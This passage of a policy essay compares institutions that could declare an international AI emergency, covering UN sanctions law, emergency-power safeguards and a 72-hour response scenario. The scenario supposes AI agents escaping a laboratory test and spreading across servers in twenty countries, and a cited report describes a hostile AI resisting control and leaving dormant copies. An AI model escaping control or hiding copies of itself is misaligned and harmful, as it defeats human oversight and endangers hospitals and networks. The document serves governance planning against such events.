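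Kadi sued in the EU's courts. The lower court held in 2005 that it had almost no power to review a Security Council decision. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi, because the EU had given him no reasons for it and no effective way to contest it. The judges reviewed only the EU's own regulation, but without that regulation EU members could not easily obey the Council.

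The court left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The EU sent Kadi a short summary of the allegations and kept the freeze. Kadi sued again and won in 2010. The highest court upheld that result in 2013 and required evidence for at least one of the reasons given. By then the UN had removed Kadi's name, almost 11 years after adding it.

Cases like Kadi's and pressure from governments and human rights groups led the Security Council to create an Ombudsperson in December 2009, an independent official who examines requests from people who want to be taken off the list. At first the Ombudsperson only gave the committee a summary of the arguments, but since 2011 a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all 15 committee members object or one of them refers the case to the full Council.

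The office is a considerable improvement, but it covers only the list for al-Qaida and the Islamic State, and the Ombudsperson cannot force governments to share secret evidence. Its reviews are also slow. Gathering information takes four months, and discussing it with the person and writing the report takes about two more. A cloud company that had to suspend a legitimate customer over an AI alert would need an answer in days.

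### When emergency powers become permanent

The Security Council made some concessions over its blacklist but kept its practice of making laws for every state. The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen tries to explain this difference in *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, published by E-International Relations. Kreuder-Sonnen calls it a "ratchet" when an organisation's temporary powers become normal and a "rollback" when opponents force the organisation to restrict them.

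| Organisation | Emergency power | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security Council | Laws for all states after September 2001 | Ratchet, with another such law in 2004 |
| Security Council | Sanctions on individual terrorism suspects | Rollback, with more protection for those listed |
| WHO | Alerts and travel advice during SARS | Ratchet, through the 2005 Regulations |
| WHO | Handling of the 2009 influenza pandemic | Rollback, with new limits on WHO |

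Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the result depends on which side persuades others about whether the power is proportionate. Supporters do better if people still fear the danger and the power seems to work, while opponents do better if the fear has faded and the power harms individuals' basic rights. Fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction remained strong in 2004, and the Council's laws mainly burdened governments. The blacklist, by contrast, hurt identifiable people, and the sense of crisis had weakened by the time the dispute over it peaked.

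This explanation fits the two Security Council cases well, especially since the most powerful states wanted to keep both powers. But persuasion may not fully explain them. The EU's judges could also stop the EU from carrying out the sanctions, which gave the Security Council a practical reason to compromise.

If Kreuder-Sonnen is right, the emergency powers over AI most likely to become permanent are those few people would notice. A ban on chatbots would anger millions and probably wouldn't last. Requiring AI companies to give an international body continuous access to their unreleased models would affect only a handful of firms, and fear of AI may persist for years. Drafters should put the firmest time limits on these less visible powers, because they can't count on public anger to end them.

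### Experts who make political decisions

In *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* (2016), the legal scholar J. Benton Heath focuses more on who uses emergency powers than on how long they last. Heath argues that bodies like WHO claim authority because of their expertise, although declaring an emergency also involves political choices that science cannot settle. Officials may then hide a political choice behind technical language, and the decision can look neither scientific nor democratic.

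Heath proposes three principles:

- "Managed decentralization" means leaving the response to national governments and professional networks where possible. Experts would meet early to judge whether these were coping, and would support a declaration only if they were not.
- "Epistemic openness" means choosing advisers whose knowledge matches the effects of the decision, including specialists in human rights and economics.
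- "Forced dissent" means requiring each adviser to write down a recommendation before the meeting, and perhaps also what evidence would change it.

The third idea, having committee members write down their opinions, responds to how WHO's committee worked during the 2009 influenza pandemic. That committee decided by consensus, and the Director-General circulated a draft statement during the meeting, so members knew which answer she preferred. Written opinions would make disagreement easier to see and would take perhaps half an hour to prepare. They would also protect an AI committee from pressure by a government or company that wanted a rival's model declared dangerous.

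Broader membership makes it harder to act quickly. Heath concedes that adding more kinds of expert may produce complicated advice, and also doubts a proposal to create separate committees for science and policy, because this could double the number of meetings. A system for declaring AI emergencies could avoid most of that delay if technical experts alone judged whether the threshold had been met. Specialists in rights and economics could join a day later, at the first review.

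Heath also warns against a "myth of speed", the belief that emergencies leave no time for argument. The warning is persuasive for Ebola, which takes months to contain, but less so for the first hours of a spreading AI agent. Even then, officials would have time to argue about whether to continue a measure after starting it.

### How governments could misuse an AI declaration

Network shutdowns are probably the most likely abuse, because governments already use them often. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. A government facing protests could switch off the phone network and say that a runaway agent was using it. The claim would be hard to disprove quickly, since the shutdown would stop outsiders from looking for the agent.

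Governments could also abuse emergency powers to censor. In March 2020 Hungary made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to spread falsehoods that obstructed the response to COVID-19. In an AI emergency, officials might need to remove forged videos of ministers giving false instructions, but a vague power to remove "AI disinformation" would also let them delete authentic videos of police violence.

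Governments may also want to seize models or computing power. Investigators could have good reasons to ask for a copy of a model's files, but the copy would be worth billions of dollars and could help a military or a competing company. They could usually test the model on its developer's machines instead. If they had to take a copy, the order should forbid them from using it for anything but the investigation and require them to delete it when the investigation ended.

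A government could also use a declaration to slow down a competitor. If the United States persuaded an international body to declare an emergency over a Chinese model, other countries might drop the model and buy an American one. Even if the danger were real, American officials might exaggerate it. China could try the same thing against an American model.

Orders that reserve computing power for a few approved companies could have a similar effect within one country. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, already thinks "a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

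An equal-treatment rule would make such favouritism harder. Any restriction would apply to every system with the same dangerous property, whatever country it came from, and officials would have to publish the test they used to identify that property. Governments would then be less eager to exaggerate the danger, because their own companies' systems might be restricted too.

### What each safeguard costs

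How much safeguards slow a response, if at all, depends mostly on whether they apply before or after officials act. If an incident doubles in size every six hours, it grows by about 6% during a half-hour delay and sixteenfold during a full-day delay.

| Safeguard | Delay before the first measure | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed list of measures | None, if the right measure is on the list | Drafters may leave out something essential |
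| Published reasons | Minutes for a short statement | Some details could help an attacker |
| Sunset clause | None | Renewal can become routine |
| Rising majorities for renewal | None | A minority can end a real emergency |
| Independent review | None if it comes afterwards, hours or days if it comes first | A late ruling may not repair the harm |

A closed list of measures would avoid the problem in *Ahmed* and would delay officials only when they need something that isn't on the list. Legislators could allow an unlisted measure for 24 hours with a judge's approval, which might take an hour or two. The international body should not be able to add to the list itself, because it could then easily enlarge its own power.

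Publishing reasons for emergency measures takes little effort, but it doesn't end an abuse by itself. India cut off the internet in Kashmir in August 2019. In January 2020, its Supreme Court ruled that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely and had to publish its orders and review them regularly. High-speed mobile internet returned throughout the region only in February 2021. In an AI emergency, officials could publish a two- or three-sentence explanation immediately and a fuller one within a day, and show any secret evidence to a reviewer.

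Sunset clauses, which end a measure on a fixed date unless someone renews it, have a mixed record. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France's parliament extended the state of emergency six times, then put several of the powers into ordinary law. Every US president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the national emergency that Carter declared over Iran in 1979. In May 2022, Hungary's government declared a new emergency over the war in Ukraine days before its COVID-19 emergency was due to end. WHO has also repeatedly renewed its recommendations, which expire after three months.

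The European Convention does little to limit how long emergencies last, because the Court has never explicitly required them to be temporary. *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights* argues that governments misuse Article 15 for entrenched, long-lasting emergencies. A sunset clause is therefore most useful when someone other than the official using the power must approve each renewal, and when the same facts cannot justify a new declaration under another name.

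Emergency powers can be made harder to renew by requiring a larger majority each time. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that a legislature should need a simple majority to continue an emergency for two months, then 60%, 70% and finally 80% for further extensions. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones. During COVID-19, however, the government used a disaster law under which a minister extended the measures every month for about two years, so the 60% requirement never applied.

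On a 20-member international board, Ackerman's scale would require 11 votes to renew an emergency the first time, then 12, 14 and 16. At the last stage, five members could end the emergency by refusing to renew it, and they might be allies of the country whose model had caused it. Two months is also far too long for the first period of an AI emergency. The board could vote after two days and then every two weeks, with the required majority rising only from the third vote. If a renewal failed, compulsory measures would end, but governments could continue to share warnings.

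Independent review best protects people whom an order affects by mistake, but a full review before every order would take too long. A duty judge could instead hear urgent challenges within 24 hours and suspend an order if the evidence looked weak. A judge should review any order that would cut off a hospital before it takes effect, because even a brief interruption could kill someone. The European Court of Human Rights similarly accepts that a state in an emergency cannot provide every safeguard at once, but it expects stricter limits as the danger declines.

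Compensation would not in itself slow the response. The Siracusa Principles call for governments to compensate people who suffer injustice because of emergency measures. An AI agreement could extend this to companies that lost business because of an unjustified order, and make the government that gave the order pay. Ministers would then have a financial reason to check a convenient accusation against a rival before acting on it, although they might also hesitate in a real emergency. To limit that hesitation, the agreement could exempt a government that acted on the evidence available at the time and withdrew the order promptly when the evidence changed.

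## Who could declare an AI emergency: the candidates compared

Nobody has clear authority to declare an international AI emergency, but there are at least seven candidates. Some, like the Security Council, already exist and mainly lack the political will, while others exist only in proposals.

### A UN coordinator

Truby proposes a global coordinator within the UN who could convene governments quickly, with help from technical experts, police and disaster specialists. Truby argues that an AI emergency would not be confined to one alliance, and that a UN system would include countries without AI expertise. Officials would communicate through authenticated, old-fashioned methods such as radio, in case people could no longer trust what they saw online. According to the NUS Centre for International Law, Truby has also asked who could legitimately negotiate for humanity with a superintelligent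 system that had escaped control.

The Secretary-General could probably appoint a coordinator today, much as Guterres set up a crisis group on food and energy in 2022. The Secretary-General would probably need a General Assembly resolution to gain the authority to declare an emergency, and the declaration would still bind nobody. Truby thinks governments already have the legal tools and need only agree on how and when to use them. Reaching that agreement is most of the difficulty, because governments rejected Guterres's Emergency Platform over the same question.

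### The Security Council and the Secretary-General

The Security Council is the only candidate that could bind every UN member under existing law. *International AI Institutions* describes a proposal by Nindler for an AI safety agency that could, in extreme cases, rely on the Council's power to authorise force. The main obstacle is the veto, which the United States or China could use to protect its own companies. Many governments may also object before a vote. The Stimson Center reports that UN members are divided over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

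The Secretary-General can warn the Security Council under Article 99 of the UN Charter without any government's permission, and the UN's scientific panel could supply the technical judgement. This arrangement would resemble WHO's system, and Guterres's Emergency Platform was the closest proposal to it.

The panel warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC. Judging an incident within hours is much harder than giving a general warning, and the panel's experts have no right to see a company's records. *The UN's New AI Panel*, an opinion article in Fair Observer, criticizes the panel for having only one expert, Yoshua Bengio, on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). In the first hours, a shortage of people who can trace an intruder through a network would matter more than a shortage of experts on artificial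 general intelligence.

### The AI security institutes

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give the AI security institutes formal roles in a crisis and place their staff closer to political leaders. They cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as one model. It was new when the WannaCry attack struck in 2017, but it could coordinate the British response because people trusted its technical judgement.

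The institutes could issue a joint alert without a treaty, though nobody would have to act on it. They are also small. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it created its institute in 2023, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major AI companies spend in a week. More worryingly, each institute belongs to a government, so a minister who wanted to protect a national AI company could delay an alert or threaten the institute's budget.

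### The United States and China together

Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so these two governments could stop a greater number of dangerous systems than any other pair. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a trip to Shanghai and Beijing to argue that neither country can manage loss of control alone. They presented a method, based on intelligence work, for spotting warning signs before a crisis. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a much larger deal. In its scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040.

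The current legal basis is much weaker. The AI incident channel is a political commitment, and the public statements about it do not mention declaring emergencies. At the same summit, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The memorandum could help if one of them mistook a runaway agent for an attack.

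Every other country would depend on the United States and China, which may disagree about the danger, and either could prevent a declaration by staying silent. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

### A new treaty body

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman has proposed an agency modelled on the IAEA. According to *International AI Institutions*, it would set safety standards, trace the people responsible for "rogue" AI and give early notice of emergencies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a far more restrictive treaty, which would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require approval for those above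 10^22.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement. Both countries would have to approve the council's decisions, and either could veto decisions made by a technical body led by a Director-General. The draft contains several provisions for urgent cases.

| Provision | Who could use it | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the training limits, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring or the definition of banned research | Director-General, immediately | Lapses after 30 days without the council's approval |
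| Pause a training run | Technical body | Either council member can veto it |
| Inspect a suspected site | Both council members must agree | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 inspections a year in each country |
| Demand an explanation from another government | Any party | Acknowledgement within 36 hours, explanation within five days |
| Sabotage, seize or attack facilities as a last resort | Any party with credible evidence | Must be necessary and proportionate, with a later review by the council |

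These powers would do little in the port example. The Director-General could tighten the limits on training, but those limits would not apply to an agent that was already running. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework focuses on training and that controlling AI systems in use would require more invasive measures.

The draft also leaves the gravest decision, whether to bomb a data centre, to individual governments. Other parties would have agreed not to treat a justified attack as aggression. The council would review the attack afterwards, but because its decisions require consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

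Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They also accept that governments could misuse its monitoring to strengthen authoritarian rule, but argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. Building such a body could take a long time. The IAEA was founded in 1957, adopted an early safeguards document in 1961 and gained stronger powers to verify compliance only in 1997.

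### Several bodies that can each raise an alert

Governments could instead agree on a common format for alerts and let several bodies issue them, including AI security institutes, computer emergency teams and the UN's scientific panel. The Carnegie Endowment's case for separate institutions supports this, and the signatories of the Paris Declaration have endorsed rapid alert systems. This approach needs little new law, because anyone may issue a warning.

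Conflicting findings would be the main problem. If the British institute warned about a model and the American one called it safe, each government could follow whichever finding suited it.

### Would a crisis break the deadlock?

None of these candidates is likely to gain much power while the United States and China put national advantage first. Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis could change that. A sudden, visible disaster leaves leaders less time to act, makes decisions harder to block and makes inaction more damaging. The opportunity soon passes, so Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have draft agreements ready. For example, the United States led the drafting of limits on HFCs, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

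Wilkinson and colleagues compare three crises to explain why some lead to lasting reform.

| Crisis | Who was harmed | Cause | Institutions beforehand | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | All the major economies | Fairly well understood | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | The Financial Stability Board and stricter bank rules |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Organisations in many countries, at random | A known software flaw | National cyber agencies, but no international body in charge | Stronger national agencies, little international reform |
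| COVID-19 | Every country, but governments blamed one another | Disputed origin | WHO, without powers of enforcement | Little lasting international reform |

They conclude that reform is most likely when all the major powers suffer alike, the cause is clear, people trust the relevant experts, and suitable institutions already exist. A failure of the main AI providers might meet these conditions, but an agent that escaped from an American laboratory and mostly damaged Chinese companies probably would not.

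The argument is plausible, but three cases cannot show which of the four conditions matters most. Wilkinson and colleagues also seem too harsh about COVID-19, because governments have since amended the International Health Regulations and adopted the Pandemic Agreement. Chernobyl and SARS support their argument better, because both led to new international rules. Their own counterexample is climate change, where decades of damage have produced only weak commitments. After the financial crisis, poorer countries had little say in the new rules, which could easily happen again with AI.

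The US–China channel gives the argument some recent support, because the two governments agreed to it two months after the Hugging Face attack. But the idea of an AI dialogue dates from their May summit, so the attack can't fully explain the agreement.

Waiting for a crisis would be dangerous, and Wilkinson and colleagues do not recommend it. They call their approach second best and want preparations to start now. But politicians could use their argument as an excuse for delay. Scher and colleagues explain that delay would be risky because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will become dangerous, and chips will be harder to track as they spread. The worst AI accidents might also leave governments unable to negotiate, whereas after Chernobyl they were still able to do so and agreed on two nuclear treaties five months later.

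### The case for having no declarer

The United States rejects global governance of AI partly because it dislikes the UN, but also because it is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself. Wilkinson and colleagues add that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model files and training methods. A central declarer might therefore lack evidence about the systems that mattered most.

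Governments could also misuse a declaration to silence critics or seize a rival's technology. *International AI Institutions* summarises an argument by Howard that central control over advanced AI would benefit companies that are already powerful and criminals willing to steal models. This is a good objection to a body that decides who may use AI, but a weaker one to a body that only issues findings.

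Hotlines and national action may also be enough. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and a lone researcher stopped its spread by buying a domain name. An international committee is unlikely to have acted faster. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line without giving anyone authority to declare a nuclear emergency.

A declarer could even slow the response, because ministers who would otherwise act on their own information might wait for an official finding and treat the lack of one as reassurance.

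Hotlines leave most countries out, however. Connecting 20 governments in pairs takes 190 lines, and connecting all 193 UN members takes 18,528. With a central contact point, each government needs only one. This is a strong reason to have a shared contact point like the IAEA's, but a contact point does not require anyone to have the power to declare an emergency. The sceptics' case is therefore much stronger against a body that gives orders than against a shared alert.

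### How the candidates compare

The ratings below are judgements about how each candidate would perform if governments gave it the job. "Independence" means independence from the states involved in the incident.

| Candidate | Speed | Technical evidence | Legitimacy | Independence | Power to secure action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN coordinator | Medium | Weak | Strong | Medium | Weak |
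| Security Council | Weak | Weak | Medium | Weak | Strong |
| Secretary-General and scientific panel | Medium | Weak | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| AI security institutes | Strong | Strong | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| United States and China | Medium | Medium | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Treaty body in the 2025 draft | Medium | Strong | Medium | Weak | Strong |
| Several alerting bodies | Strong | Strong | Medium | Strong | Weak |

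The institutes would be fast because their staff could examine an incident and issue an alert without a vote. A system with several alerting bodies would be as fast as the quickest of them. A UN coordinator could decide within hours, but only after collecting evidence from others. The Secretary-General could write to the Council in an hour, although the scientific panel took about two months to publish its account of the Hugging Face attack. The United States and China could act in an afternoon if they agreed, but disagreement could stop them from acting at all. The treaty's Director-General could change some rules at once but would need both governments' approval for an inspection. The Security Council has acted within a day against an invasion but took months to respond to COVID-19.

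Developers already give the institutes some access to their models, and the treaty's inspectors would see training code and data. A system with several bodies would combine what the institutes know with what emergency teams learn from examining victims' machines. The American and Chinese governments can press their own companies for information, but may learn nothing until a company has found the problem itself. The three UN candidates would depend on whatever governments and companies sent them.

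A UN coordinator would have the broadest legitimacy if the General Assembly created the post. The Secretary-General has a similar claim to legitimacy, but governments have already refused to give that office standing emergency authority. Every UN member has accepted the Security Council's powers, though many doubt those powers should extend to AI. The institutes have technical credibility but represent few countries. Different governments would trust different alerting bodies, and few would trust all of them. States would join the treaty voluntarily, but two of them would run it. A joint US–China decision would give the rest of the world no say.

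Independence is hardest for the candidates that the United States and China control. Each could block the Security Council or the treaty's Executive Council, and a joint declaration would need both of them even if one had caused the emergency. A UN coordinator would not work for any government but would need governments' money and cooperation, and the permanent members can deny a Secretary-General a second term. A government can pressure its own institute but not so easily the others. If several bodies could issue alerts, silencing all of them would be harder still.

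The Security Council can give binding orders, the United States and China can act against most leading developers, and the treaty's council could pause training and call for sanctions. A UN coordinator, the Secretary-General, the institutes and a group of alerting bodies could only ask others to act. All three candidates with strong powers are weak on independence, because governments give strong powers only to bodies they can control.

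### Seventy-two hours

AI Futures Project argues that most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed scenario in which they succeed. The scenario here tests three candidates that already exist in some form: the institutes, the United States and China together, and the Security Council.

At hour 0, a hospital in Belgium notices that its servers are slow. AI agents have escaped from a test at a laboratory in California and are running on 100 machines in 20 other countries, including Belgium, Brazil, China and Japan. The number of machines doubles every six hours. The agents depend on the laboratory's model, so the laboratory could stop them by closing the accounts they use, but it believes they are still inside the test.

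By hour 8, Belgium's cyber emergency team has found the agents and warned the other EU countries affected. EU cybersecurity law requires hospitals to report serious incidents within 24 hours and provides for warnings between member states. Nobody knows whose model is directing the agents. In the table, L marks a step based on existing law and A marks an assumption.

| Hour | AI security institutes | United States and China | Security Council |
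| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Belgium asks three institutes to examine the agents (A) | Chinese investigators find the agents and suspect an American attack (A) | Belgian diplomats wait for better evidence (A) |
| 14 | The institutes ask every large developer to look for stray agents (A) | China asks the United States for an explanation through the new channel (A) | Belgium consults its allies (A) |
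| 18 | The laboratory finds its agents and closes their accounts (A) | US officials ask American developers to search (A) | Belgium asks for an urgent Council meeting (L) |
| 30 | National teams clean the affected machines (A) | The laboratory finds its agents and closes their accounts (A) | The Council meets (L) but does not know the source (A) |
| 36 | The institutes look for inactive copies (A) | The two governments tell the other countries what happened (A) | Diplomats argue about whether to blame anyone (A) |
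| 60 | Ministers order the last reluctant owners to disconnect (L, in some countries) | National teams clean the affected machines (A) | The Council orders states to make developers search (L), and nobody vetoes it (A) |
| 66 | The institutes find no active copies (A) | The two governments say the danger has passed (A) | The laboratory finds its agents and closes their accounts (A) |
| 72 | The institutes end the alert (A) | Other countries ask for proof (A) | National teams start cleaning the affected machines (A) |

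Assuming growth did not slow, the agents would be on 800 machines if the laboratory stopped them at hour 18, 3,200 if it stopped them at hour 30, and 204,800 if it stopped them at hour 66. How soon somebody asks the right laboratory to search therefore makes a large difference.

Existing reporting deadlines would not make up for that delay. If the laboratory found its agents at hour 18, it would have until hour 42 to report under California's 24-hour deadline, if that applied, and until hour 66 under the EU's two-day deadline.

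The scenario makes favorable assumptions about all three candidates. It assumes that the laboratory searched when the institutes asked, though no law would have required it to. It assumes that either government could ask a question through the channel between the United States and China, though the two countries have not explained how. Perhaps its most optimistic assumption is that the Council would vote unanimously in under three days.

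Small changes to the scenario would also reverse the ranking. If the laboratory refused to cooperate, the institutes could do little, but the US government might be able to force it to. If the agents had stolen a copy of the model, closing their accounts would no longer stop them. Governments would then have to disconnect machines in twenty countries, and a Council order could matter a great deal if one of those countries refused.

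### Splitting the decision

An obvious response is to let technical bodies raise the alarm and leave coercive measures to governments. Proposals differ in how closely they connect the two. *International AI Institutions* describes a treaty, proposed by Wilson in 2013, under which experts would decide whether there were "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology. If they found such grounds, states would have to regulate or temporarily ban the research. This would make the experts' finding hard to ignore, but it would also give governments a strong reason to interfere with it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General can change certain rules first, and governments then have 30 days to approve the change. This is much faster, but it could leave a mistaken shutdown in place for as long as 30 days.

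*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides responses by the kind of incident. In an accidental loss of control, such as when automated systems interact too fast for people to supervise, circuit breakers would act automatically and reset quickly, like a halt in stock trading. If an AI system were deliberately resisting human control, authorised officials would escalate step by step, from closer monitoring to shutting down networks or even power supplies.

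This distinction is useful for planning, but officials may not be able to apply it in time. At hour 10 in the Belgian scenario, nobody could tell whether the agents were faulty, hostile or following a criminal's orders. The harm a measure would do is much easier to judge, so it is a better basis for deciding who must approve the measure.

| Measure | Who could authorise it |
| --- | --- |
| Ask developers to search for stray agents and keep records | Any one recognised technical body |
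| Put response teams on standby and ask companies to suspend suspicious accounts | Two technical bodies from different countries |
| Declare an international emergency | An international official, after hearing from an expert committee |
| Force owners to disconnect machines or withdraw a model | National ministers, under their own laws |
| Impose measures on a state that refuses to act | The Security Council |

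Requiring a second body to agree would prevent many false alarms. Suppose five bodies each have a 2% chance of raising a false alarm in a given month and a 60% chance of recognising a real emergency early. If their judgements were independent, the results would be:

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm in a month | Chance of catching a real emergency early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One body is enough | 1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6% | 1 − 0.4^5 = 99% |
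| Two bodies must agree | 0.4% | 91% |

The numbers are only illustrative, and real bodies would make some of the same mistakes because they would share evidence. But the numbers show why a single body should be able to request a search, while anything more disruptive should need a second body to agree.

A split system can fail if the technical bodies raise an alert and the politicians do nothing. Governments could agree to respond publicly within six hours, either by acting or by explaining why they won't. A reluctant minister could still refuse to act, but would have to defend that decision.

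Ending an emergency needs a similar division. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system could leave dormant copies behind and return when governments relax their controls, so somebody has to search for copies first. Compulsory orders could still expire on a fixed date while the technical bodies kept the alert open and continued to search.

The United States might accept this arrangement more readily than a central authority. American officials could take part in the alerts, and no foreign body would gain the power to shut down an American model except the Security Council, where the United States already has a veto.
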